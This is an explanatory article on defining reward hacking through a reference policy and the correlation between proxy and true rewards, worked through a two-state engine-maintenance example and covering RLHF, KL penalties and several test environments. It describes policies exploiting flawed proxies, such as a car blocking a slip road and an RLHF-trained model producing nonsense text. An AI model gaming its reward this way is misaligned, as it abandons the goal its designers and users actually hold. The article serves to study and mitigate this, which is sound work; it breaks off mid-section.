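# Defining reward hacking by a reference policy and the correlation between proxy and true reward

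## What are proxy rewards, reference policies and occupancy measures?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a number (the reward) after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reward function supplies these numbers. People write it by hand or train it on data, and for any complicated job it only approximates what they want. Reward hacking occurs when a program gets very good at earning the approximate reward but does the real job badly. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a short conference talk, opens with the usual example of a boat-racing game in which the boat never finishes its laps and collects points by repeatedly crashing into the wall.

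Laidlaw says in the talk that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it, but defining it is hard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, proposes a definition. It judges both the reward function and the program's behaviour against a reference policy, a way of behaving that people already accept. The paper mostly calls this the base policy. The definition relies on several concepts, and a single bus engine is enough to illustrate all of them.

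### A decision problem with two states

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a toy problem about engine maintenance. At each inspection the engine is either good or worn, and the manager either keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and half the time the engine is worn by the next inspection. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing the engine costs 0.5, whether it is good or worn, and guarantees a good engine at the next inspection.

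This is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (good, worn), a set of actions (keep, replace), probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Rawat sets it to 0.9, so a reward ten inspections away counts for about 35% of the same reward today. Adding up the discounted rewards gives a policy's score. Laidlaw and colleagues use a rescaled version, the normalized return:

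J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, and s and a are the state and action at each step. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average of the rewards. A policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of 1.

The occupancy measure uses the same weights to count visits in place of rewards:

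μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × (P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …)

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a policy's occupancy measure as the discounted frequency with which the policy visits a state-action pair. These frequencies sum to 1 over all pairs, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. Another version is defined over states alone.

The two definitions fit together in one line:

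J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. It adds up rewards step by step, and the right-hand side adds up the same rewards after grouping the steps by what happened in them. A policy therefore affects its return only through its occupancy measure, and most of the theory that follows relies on this fact.

In Rawat's example, the best policy keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one. Starting from a good engine, it spends a discounted share of 0.6897 of its time with a good engine and 0.3103 with a worn one. The average reward is 0.6897 × 1 + 0.3103 × (−0.5), or about 0.534. Rawat also solves for the unscaled sum of discounted rewards and gets 5.3448. Multiplying this by 1 − 0.9 gives the same average, about 0.534.

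### A true reward, a proxy and an accepted policy

Suppose now that Rawat's rewards express what the depot wants, but the depot can't measure how much an engine yields. Rawat's rewards are then the true reward, which the learning program never receives. The depot does log which buses ran and what it spent on engines, so it gives the program 1 for every period in which the bus runs and −0.5 for every replacement. This is a proxy reward, a reward function that the program optimizes in place of the true one. Its only error is that it credits a worn engine with 1 when the engine yields 0.2.

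Suppose also that the depot has a maintenance crew whose work everyone finds tolerable. The crew keeps every good engine and replaces a worn one half the time, and we take this behavior as the reference policy. To calculate its occupancy, let x be the share of time the engine is good. The starting state contributes 0.1, and under this policy the chance of a good engine at the next step is one half from either state, so x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The engine is worn for the other 0.45, which the crew splits evenly between keeping and replacing.

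A program that optimizes the log will instead keep the engine forever, because running the bus scores 1 in both states and no action scores more. The same algebra gives this always-keep policy a share of 0.18 in the good state and 0.82 in the worn state.

| State and action | True reward | Proxy reward | Crew's share of time | Always-keep policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
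| Worn, keep | 0.2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.82 |
| Worn, replace | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 | 0 |
| **Return under the true reward** | | | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| **Return under the proxy reward** | | | 0.66 | 1 |

The table leaves out replacing a good engine because neither policy does it. The proxy return rises by half, while the true return falls by more than a quarter.

On the evidence the depot had, the log was a reasonable thing to optimize, because it was highly correlated with the true reward. Correlation is the standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, we subtract each reward's average, divide by its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average), multiply the two results, and average the products. The result always lies between −1 and 1. All these averages are taken over a distribution that sets how often each situation counts, which here is the occupancy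 measure. Under the crew's occupancy measure, the correlation between the log and the true reward is 0.86.

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards depends on the policy, even when both reward functions stay the same. Under Rawat's best policy, the correlation is exactly 1, because the one pair on which the two rewards disagree never comes up. Under the always-keep policy, the proxy reward is always 1, and a constant doesn't correlate with anything. So any claim that a proxy correlates with the true reward has to specify the policy.

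### How far apart are two policies?

The always-keep policy did badly because it spent most of its time keeping worn engines, which the crew did much less often. The likelihood ratio measures this difference for each state-action pair by dividing the optimized policy's occupancy by the reference policy's. The ratio is 0.18/0.55, or about 0.33, for keeping a good engine, and 0.82/0.225, or about 3.6, for keeping a worn one. For replacing a worn engine, it is 0.

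These ratios convert averages under one policy into averages under another. Multiplying each reward by its ratio and averaging under the crew's occupancy gives the always-keep policy's return, 0.55 × 0.33 × 1 + 0.225 × 3.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.35, as in the table. Rawat calls the ratio an importance ratio and points out that the conversion is exact only if the reference policy sometimes visits every pair that the other policy visits. Otherwise, some ratios have a zero in the denominator.

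Two summary numbers boil the ratios down to a single distance. Write μ for the optimized policy's occupancy and μ₀ for the reference policy's.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio under the optimized policy: Σ μ × ln(μ/μ₀).

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of μ/μ₀ from 1 under the reference policy: Σ μ₀ × (μ/μ₀ − 1)². Laidlaw and colleagues write it as the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 under the optimized policy, which gives the same value.

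Both are zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For a simple example, we can ignore the actions and look only at the state, which is either good or worn. The crew's occupancy measure gives these states probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the always-keep policy's gives them 0.18 and 0.82. Dividing the always-keep policy's probabilities by the crew's gives ratios of 0.33 for good and 1.82 for worn.

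- KL divergence: 0.18 × ln 0.33 + 0.82 × ln 1.82 = −0.20 + 0.49 = 0.29
- Chi-squared divergence: 0.55 × (0.33 − 1)² + 0.45 × (1.82 − 1)² = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55

Including actions again raises the KL divergence to 0.86 and the chi-squared divergence to 2.04, because the two policies also treat a worn engine differently. The chi-squared divergence grows faster because it squares the deviation, while KL takes a logarithm. Which is the better penalty depends on what one assumes about the proxy's errors.

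### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, is the most prominent setting in which people already keep a program close to a reference policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. In the terms used above, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

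The reward model is a proxy for the true reward behind people's preferences. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers have to train this stand-in because no one can access the true reward. Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and says that this is why the optimization needs restraining.

The restraint is a KL penalty. The reference policy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, usually after supervised fine-tuning, which means training on human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) shows that the penalty amounts to a correction of the reward for each response:

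adjusted reward = reward model's score − β × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the current model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the current model's responses, is the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions. It is calculated from the probabilities of actions and has no term for the states that those actions lead to.

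### When does a bad result count as hacking?

Informally, reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy leads to low true reward. The always-keep policy seems to fit this definition. But Laidlaw and colleagues find two problems with the definition, and the engine example illustrates both.

First, a failure counts as reward hacking only if the proxy was reasonable to begin with, and the informal version has no test for that. Suppose the depot had rewarded the program for the exact negative of the true reward. The program would replace the engine at every inspection, and the true return would fall to −0.5, far below anything in the table. It would be odd to call this reward hacking, because the program did what the depot had mistakenly asked for.

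The second gap is that it's unclear how bad the result must be to count as reward hacking. Suppose another proxy led the program to replace a worn engine three times out of four. The true return would be about 0.51, which is mediocre compared with the best possible 0.53 but still better than the crew's 0.48. The same difficulty comes up in RLHF. Everyone agrees that something has gone wrong with the reward when heavy optimization leaves a chatbot producing nonsense, but there is no obvious threshold for deciding this when the text is only mediocre.

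Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to distinguish reward hacking from both a bad objective and a mediocre result. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's occupancy measure, and a result counts as hacking if its true return is lower than the reference policy's. The reference policy suits this role because, as Laidlaw describes it in the talk, it is the behaviour that gave rise to the proxy, either as what the designer had in mind or as the source of the training data.

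Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. Rawat's survey also includes a more cautious crew that replaces the engine at nine out of ten inspections, whatever its condition, and has a true return of about −0.35. The program that runs every engine until it fails has a much higher true return than this crew.

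## What does the correlation-based definition of reward hacking say?

Laidlaw and colleagues derive two requirements for any definition of reward hacking from these gaps. The definition must exclude unreasonable proxies, such as the negated true reward, and it must set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Earlier definitions fail at least one.

### Where earlier definitions fall short

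In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair on a set of policies if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the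 two rooms twice as much.

This robot has only eight policies. With a richer set, almost no proxies are unhackable. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any such set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. This result applies to the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. It also applies to the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, so considering only the policies a competent learner would find doesn't help. On a finite set where at least two policies differ in their occupancy, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies and doesn't rank them all exactly as the true reward does.

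A policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy measure, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat slice through the space of occupancy measures. If the slices for two rewards are at different angles, any move into the wedge between them raises one return and lowers the other. Any open set of policies contains two policies that differ by such a move, but a finite set may not.

Laidlaw and colleagues shorten this result to the claim that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. The theorem is a bit narrower, since it concerns the ranking of policies and needs a policy set that contains an open set. But their complaint that the standard is too strict is still right, as the bus engine example shows. Suppose the depot's log recorded 0.3 for a worn engine, when the true value is 0.2, and was otherwise correct. A program that fully optimized this log would keep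 good engines and replace worn ones, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Yet the pair is still hackable, because the log reverses the order of two other policies. One replaces every worn engine and, needlessly, one good engine in five, and its return is 0.38 under both the true reward and the log. The other runs the engine forever, and its return is 0.35 under the true reward but 0.43 under the log.

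The negated true reward is also hackable under this definition, so the definition doesn't meet the first requirement. It has no threshold either, because any reversal counts, however small it is and however good both policies are. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. They point out that a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return is little cause for worry if optimization is unlikely to find it, such as one that solves climate change when a robot is only learning to wash dishes. They kept the strict version because no one can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through. Unhackability is therefore a sensible standard for anyone who plans to optimize a proxy without restraint, but it's much less useful for identifying the cases that people call reward hacking.

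Research on robust Markov decision processes instead assumes that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most some constant c at every state-action pair. Any policy's proxy and true returns then also differ by at most c, so a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short of the best true return by at most 2c. It is hard to find a c small enough to be useful. The depot's original log is off by 0.8 on a worn engine, which allows a shortfall of 1.6, but the best possible engine policy is only about 1.03 better than the worst. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so the assumption doesn't apply.

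Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward at some state-action pair, so only overestimates count. But if a designer added 100 to the true reward everywhere, the resulting proxy would overestimate every pair and still rank every policy correctly. The negated true reward would also count as hacking, because it overestimates wherever the true reward is strongly negative. The definition can be met even if no policy ever goes near the pair in question. Singha adds that a program optimizing such a proxy may end up with a policy that performs badly under the true reward. On that reading, a large overestimate is a risk factor for hacking, and we still need a definition of hacking itself.

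### The two definitions

Laidlaw and colleagues meet both requirements with the reference policy. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, π₀ for the reference policy and μ₀ for its occupancy measure. Definition 4.1 in their paper covers the proxy. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy with respect to π₀ if

average under μ₀ of [(R̃(s, a) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ̃] × [(R(s, a) − J(π₀, R)) / σ] = r, with r > 0

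Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards, also taken under μ₀. This is the ordinary correlation, with the reference policy's returns, J(π₀, R̃) and J(π₀, R), as the means.

For the depot's log and the maintenance crew, r is 0.856. Keeping a good engine contributes 0.248 to this total, keeping a worn one contributes −0.055, and replacing a worn one contributes 0.663. So more than three quarters of the correlation comes from replacements, where both rewards fall well below their averages. The always-keep policy never replaces an engine, so it never enters the situation that made the log look like a good proxy. It spends most of its time keeping worn engines, which is the one situation where the log is wrong.

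The definition measures correlation over the reference policy's occupancy because the proxy comes from that policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of traffic control. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The designer never considered whether it would still be a good measure if cars parked on the slip road. Likewise, a learned reward is fitted to people's judgements of samples from some policy, so the only fair test of it is on that policy's behaviour.

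The correlation r weights each state-action pair by the share of time the reference policy spends on it. A pair that the reference policy never visits has a weight of zero, so the proxy can differ from the true reward by any amount there without changing r. This is deliberate, and it lets the definition cover cases that the bounded-error approach has to exclude.

Correlation also doesn't depend on units or offsets. The true reward plus 100, or the true reward tripled, has a correlation of 1 with the original. The negated true reward has a correlation of −1 and an unrelated reward has a correlation of 0, so neither is a proxy in this sense, which meets the first requirement. A proxy only needs an r above zero, and some of the objections to the definition arise because this condition is so weak.

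Definition 4.2 covers the outcome. Suppose R̃ is an r-correlated proxy with respect to π₀. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ earns less true reward than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

The proxy itself is hackable if this inequality holds for some policy that is optimal for R̃.

"Reward hacking" describes a particular trained policy, which need not be optimal, while "hackable" describes the proxy and refers only to its optimal policies. If several policies tie for the highest proxy return, a single bad one among them makes the proxy hackable. This is reasonable because the proxy doesn't reward the learner for avoiding the bad policy.

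The reference return is the threshold because the reference policy is already available, and the designer may be better off using it if optimizing the proxy produces something worse. A policy that does at least as well as the reference policy doesn't count as hacking, even if its return is far below the best possible.

We can compare four candidate proxies on the engine problem, using the crew as the reference policy for each. The crew's true return is 0.48.

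| Proxy | Largest error at any pair | Hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define it | Correlation under the crew | True return after full optimization | Definitions 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot's log (worn engine credited with 1) | 0.8 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.35 | Hackable proxy |
| Better log (worn engine credited with 0.3) | 0.1 | Yes | 0.998 | 0.53 | Proxy, not hackable |
| True reward plus 100 | 100 | No | 1 | 0.53 | Proxy, not hackable |
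| Negated true reward | 2 | Yes | −1 | −0.50 | Not a proxy |

A proxy's largest error is a poor guide to harm here, since the proxy with by far the largest error is harmless. Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, the better log falls in the same class as the negated true reward. The depot's log stands out only in the last column. It looked sensible on the crew's record but led to worse results than the crew's.

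*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later used the correlation-based definition as the standard for its own method, describing it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. It shows that a policy optimal for the reward functions it studies gets at least as much true reward as the reference policy, so those reward functions aren't hackable under this definition.

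### Why a learned reward usually counts as a proxy

A hand-written reward meets Definition 4.1 if the designer's intuition was sound. For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.8 that a reward with a small average squared error on the reference policy's behaviour must be highly correlated with the true reward on that behaviour.

According to the lemma, r is at least 1 − ε if the average of (R − R̃)² under μ₀ is at most ε times σ², the variance of the true reward. This bound is informative when ε is below 1.

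The proof starts by splitting the average squared error into parts:

average of (R − R̃)² = σ² + σ̃² − 2 Cov(R, R̃) + (J(π₀, R) − J(π₀, R̃))²

Cov(R, R̃) is the covariance, the average product of the two rewards' deviations from their means, and it equals r × σ × σ̃. The last term is a square, so it can't be negative, and we can drop it without breaking the inequality. That leaves σ² + σ̃² − 2 Cov(R, R̃) ≤ εσ², which rearranges to

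2 Cov(R, R̃) ≥ (1 − ε)σ² + σ̃² ≥ (1 − ε)(σ² + σ̃²)

The second step multiplies σ̃² by 1 − ε, which only makes the right-hand side smaller. Since (σ − σ̃)² can't be negative either, σ² + σ̃² is at least 2σσ̃. Substituting this gives 2 Cov(R, R̃) ≥ 2(1 − ε)σσ̃, and dividing both sides by 2σσ̃ gives r ≥ 1 − ε.

The bound is a little loose. Applying the same inequality directly to (1 − ε)σ² and σ̃², without the second step, gives r ≥ √(1 − ε). The depot log's only error under the crew is 0.8, on 22.5% of the crew's time, so its average squared error is 0.144. Dividing by the variance of the true reward, 0.382, gives an ε of about 0.38. The lemma then guarantees a correlation of at least 0.62, and the tighter version guarantees at least 0.79. The actual correlation is 0.86.

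Developers can get a small squared error by fitting R̃ with least-squares regression to state-action pairs sampled from the reference policy, as long as the fit generalizes to new samples from that policy. RLHF reward models, however, usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which only determine differences in reward between those responses. A model could predict every comparison correctly and still overestimate the rewards of all responses to one prompt and underestimate those of all responses to another, which would raise its squared error and could lower its correlation with the true reward. So for RLHF, the lemma makes a positive correlation plausible, but developers still have to check it.

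None of this protects against unrestricted optimization. An error of 100 standard deviations adds only 0.01 to ε if it falls on a state-action pair that takes up a millionth of the reference policy's time, but an optimizer may go straight to that pair.

### Five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the definitions fit cases that people already call reward hacking. They needed settings where they could evaluate the true reward, so they used four fairly realistic environments and a small grid puzzle. In each one, they chose a reference policy, plotted the proxy and true rewards of the state-action pairs it visits, and then trained a policy on the proxy without regularization.

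The traffic environment simulates a highway with a slip road, where a few autonomous cars mix with a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The reference policy is a network trained to copy recorded actions from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. This technique is called behavioural cloning. In the exploit, an autonomous car stops on the slip road and stays there. No one behind it can merge, so the cars already on the highway drive without interruption and the average speed rises. Commute times for everyone stuck on the slip road grow for as long as the simulation runs. This is the clearest case of an unbounded error, because the gap between the two rewards widens the longer the car stands still.

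In the pandemic environment, the policy receives test results from a simulated population and sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The simulator models COVID-19 with a modified version of a standard infection model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infected to recovered. The true reward includes the political cost of certain decisions, but the proxy omits it, so a policy can increase that cost without losing proxy reward. The reference policy was trained by behavioural cloning on a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used.

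The glucose environment extends an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The reference policy copies a feedback controller that the simulator's original designers tuned. A policy that optimizes the proxy saves money by giving less insulin, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

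For RLHF, the researchers followed earlier studies in using a large reward model, with 8 billion parameters, as the true reward. It stands in for what people want. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, trained on a public dataset of preferences, and the reference policy is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. Heavily optimizing a reward model like this proxy produces nonsensical text.

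The last environment is a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many tomatoes are watered. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler at the end of a narrow hallway, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The researchers created the reference policy by training the robot on the true reward, then making it take a random action 10% of the time so that the policy could still be improved. When trained on the proxy without restraint, the robot goes to the sprinkler.

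In all five environments, the proxy and true rewards correlate positively over the reference policy's behaviour, so every proxy meets Definition 4.1. When a policy is trained on any of these proxies, the correlation breaks down over that policy's behaviour, and the true reward drops below the reference level. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Its last column shows the result of training directly on the true reward.

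| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy, no penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

These drops are too large to be noise. The runs vary most in the pandemic environment, where the standard deviation is 6.86 and the drop is 17.31. The drops are also larger than the gains from training on the true reward. In traffic, training on the true reward improves on the reference policy by 1.35 thousand, while training on the proxy loses about 55 thousand. The drop is about 40 times the gain in traffic, 18 times for glucose, 1.8 times for the pandemic and 1.3 times for the tomatoes. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, training started from the reference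 policy, so the program began with acceptable behaviour and moved away from it.

The RLHF result needs more caution than the others because its true reward is itself a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on this reward for comparison because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization. They measured how much training a chatbot on a small reward model lowers its score under a much larger one.

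The experiments also show that reward hacking occurred in five trained policies, which doesn't strictly prove that the proxies are "hackable". Definition 4.2 calls a proxy hackable if its optimal policies do badly, and we can rarely prove that a policy found by reinforcement learning is optimal. It's still natural to infer that the proxies are hackable, especially where the exploit is as simple as stopping a car.

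The bigger limitation is the choice of cases. The traffic, pandemic and glucose environments come from a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who had already presented them as examples of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test penalties against hacking, so they chose training settings mainly to make sure that the policies optimized the proxy properly and that hacking occurred when there was no penalty. That's a fair way to test a remedy, but it shows only that the definition fits five cases everyone already agreed were reward hacking. It can't show whether the definition would also wrongly label other cases as hacking. The study by Pan and colleagues offered candidates for that check, since by Skalse and colleagues' count it found reward hacking in only five of its nine settings.

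## Which cases does the definition misclassify?

The five test environments were easy cases because each had an obvious exploit and a large drop in true reward. The definition is more likely to misclassify cases where optimization goes too far but still leaves a gain in true reward, where the reference policy is weak, where training fails, or where a harmless proxy gives rewards at different times from the true reward.

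### A decline that stops above the reference

Suppose the reference policy earns a true reward of 0. As training optimizes the proxy further, the true reward rises to 1, then falls to 0.3 and stays there. Under Definition 4.2 this isn't reward hacking, because 0.3 is more than the reference policy earns. But the policy has lost most of its earlier gain, and many researchers would call it hacking.

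Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a definition that counts this case as hacking. They study methods that select among a language model's responses without retraining the model. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization. They say hacking begins when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model keep rising. This definition compares the true reward with its peak, so a fall from 1 to 0.3 counts as hacking.

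A recent example of this usage is *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which plots best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical reasoning problems, and describes the rise and fall in accuracy as reward hacking. Both papers cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's earlier work on the pattern, first posted in 2022.

The two standards can disagree widely about when hacking begins. Suppose a response's true quality equals its proxy percentile, as a fraction, up to 0.9, but the top tenth of responses are flawed and have a quality of 0.2. The correlation between quality and percentile is 0.67, and the reference model's average quality is 0.425. Best-of-n reaches its highest average quality, 0.546, at n = 3. By the peak standard, hacking begins at n = 4, when the average first falls. By the reference standard, it begins at n = 10, when the average first drops below 0.425. If the flawed responses had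 a quality of 0.6 instead, the average would peak at n = 6 and then fall towards 0.6. It would never drop below the reference model's average, now 0.465, so no value of n would count as hacking by the reference standard.

A result from Khalaf and colleagues connects the two standards for soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random, with a parameter λ that sets how strongly it favours high scores. As λ rises, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the proxy's percentile under the current distribution. At λ = 0 that distribution is the reference model, so a positive correlation there means the true reward rises at first. (Definition 4.1 uses raw scores instead of percentiles, which can change the correlation.) The true reward peaks when the covariance, and therefore the correlation, reaches zero. Hacking begins at that point under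 the peak standard, but only once the earlier gains have been lost under the reference standard.

Best-of-n and several related methods shift probability towards high scores. Under some conditions on how they do this, the true reward provably has at most one turning point, so its curve can take only four shapes.

| True reward as optimization increases | Term used by Khalaf and colleagues | Definitions 4.1 and 4.2, if the initial slope has the sign of the correlation |
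|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement | Proxy, no hacking |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Proxy, and hacking only below the reference |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | Not a proxy |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline | Not a proxy |

Laidlaw and colleagues have a reasonable reply on the second row, since a designer who ends up at 0.3 is still better off than with the reference policy. The reference standard can also be applied to a single trained policy, while the peak standard needs a series of policies, and the peak may move if the designer uses a different algorithm.

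But a designer choosing n needs to know where true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues built an algorithm to find the peak, which requires a one-time sample of true rewards. In one of their tests, the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ still earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. So a policy can fall well short of the achievable true reward without counting as hacking under Definition 4.2.

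*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* sets a stricter threshold, calling a proxy misspecified if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. Because this test counts even trivial shortfalls, it suits a method for repairing rewards better than a definition of hacking. The paper deals with settings where no high-performing reference policy is available, which is where judging by a reference policy works least well.

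### One program, five references

The depot's always-keep policy has a true return of 0.346. The table compares it with five maintenance crews, three of which replace engines at random, regardless of condition.

| Reference crew | Crew's true return | Correlation of the log with the true reward | Is always-keep hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces every worn engine and no good ones | 0.534 | 1 | Yes |
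| Replaces half the worn engines and no good ones | 0.483 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Replaces one engine in ten at random | 0.360 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Replaces one engine in five at random | 0.340 | 0.76 | No |
| Replaces nine engines in ten at random | −0.354 | 0.99 | No |

The program, the log and the engines are the same in every row, but raising the rate of random replacement from one in ten to one in five reverses the definition's classification.

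The correlation also changes, but it doesn't predict the definition's verdict. It is almost perfect under both the most wasteful crew and the best crew, because both hardly ever keep a worn engine and so almost never encounter the log's one error. Yet optimizing the log does the most damage relative to the reference when the reference is the best crew.

The natural defence of the definition is that whether a policy counts as reward hacking should depend on the reference policy. If a depot's crew throws away nine engines in ten, the depot gains from switching to the program that always keeps them, and it would be odd to call that reward hacking.

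This defence works for deciding which policy to run, but not for defining "reward hacking", which in ordinary use also describes how a program earns its reward. The always-keep program exploits the same mistake in the log in all five rows. Hacking rates from studies with different reference policies therefore aren't directly comparable, and a developer could avoid having a policy classified as hacking by choosing a poor reference. Definition 4.1 limits the choice somewhat, since the reference should be the behaviour that gave rise to the proxy, but it doesn't require that behaviour to be good.

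The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues are fairly safe from this problem. In the traffic experiment, the true reward fell so far that only an extremely bad reference policy would change the classification. The margin is smaller in the tomato grid, where adding enough randomness to the reference policy would make the same sprinkler-seeking robot count as an improvement.

### Bad training without any exploit

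Definition 4.2 applies to any policy that was "optimized for" the proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy. Read literally, this includes policies from training runs that went wrong. Suppose a bug makes the depot's program replace every engine at every inspection. Its true return is −0.5, compared with the original crew's 0.48, and its return on the log is also −0.5, compared with the crew's 0.66. The program hasn't exploited the log, because it is bad at the proxy task too.

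The clause on hackable proxies helps here because it covers only policies that are optimal for the proxy. The better log, which assigns 0.3 to a worn engine, isn't hackable, so if a program trained on it does worse than the crew, the problem must be in the training.

But we can't use the clause to determine what happened in a particular run. The original log is hackable, and a buggy program trained on it would still fall under the first part of the definition. Reserving the word "hacking" for optimal policies wouldn't fix this, because a car that blocks the slip road is exploiting the proxy even if blocking it another way would raise the average speed slightly more. We also rarely know whether a policy is optimal in complex environments.

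A better fix would be to require that the policy earn more proxy reward than the reference policy does. The definition would then exclude the buggy program but still include the car. The definition from Khalaf and colleagues similarly requires the proxy reward to keep rising while the true reward falls. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their experiments with this in mind, but they didn't write the condition into their definition. The condition wouldn't separate a program that found a flaw by searching from one that drifted into it by accident, but this matters little to a designer, since the proxy reinforces the behaviour either way.

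*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes the same ambiguity in tests of learned rewards. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch how the policy behaves. If it behaves badly, the tester can't tell whether the reward or the training failed.

A good result can also hide a flaw in the proxy. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the policy to C, the user's least favourite. Under Definition 4.2, this proxy isn't hackable while A is available. Once A is gone, it is hackable against any reference policy that sometimes chooses B, provided the proxy still meets Definition 4.1. Whether a proxy is hackable in one environment is therefore little guide to whether it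 is hackable in another.

### A harmless proxy with a negative correlation

The clearest error concerns reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward without changing which policies are best. Designers use it to give a learner earlier feedback. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. Over a whole run, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, at the next step. The discounting makes these cancel exactly, and only −Φ(first state) is left. The policy has no influence over the first state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

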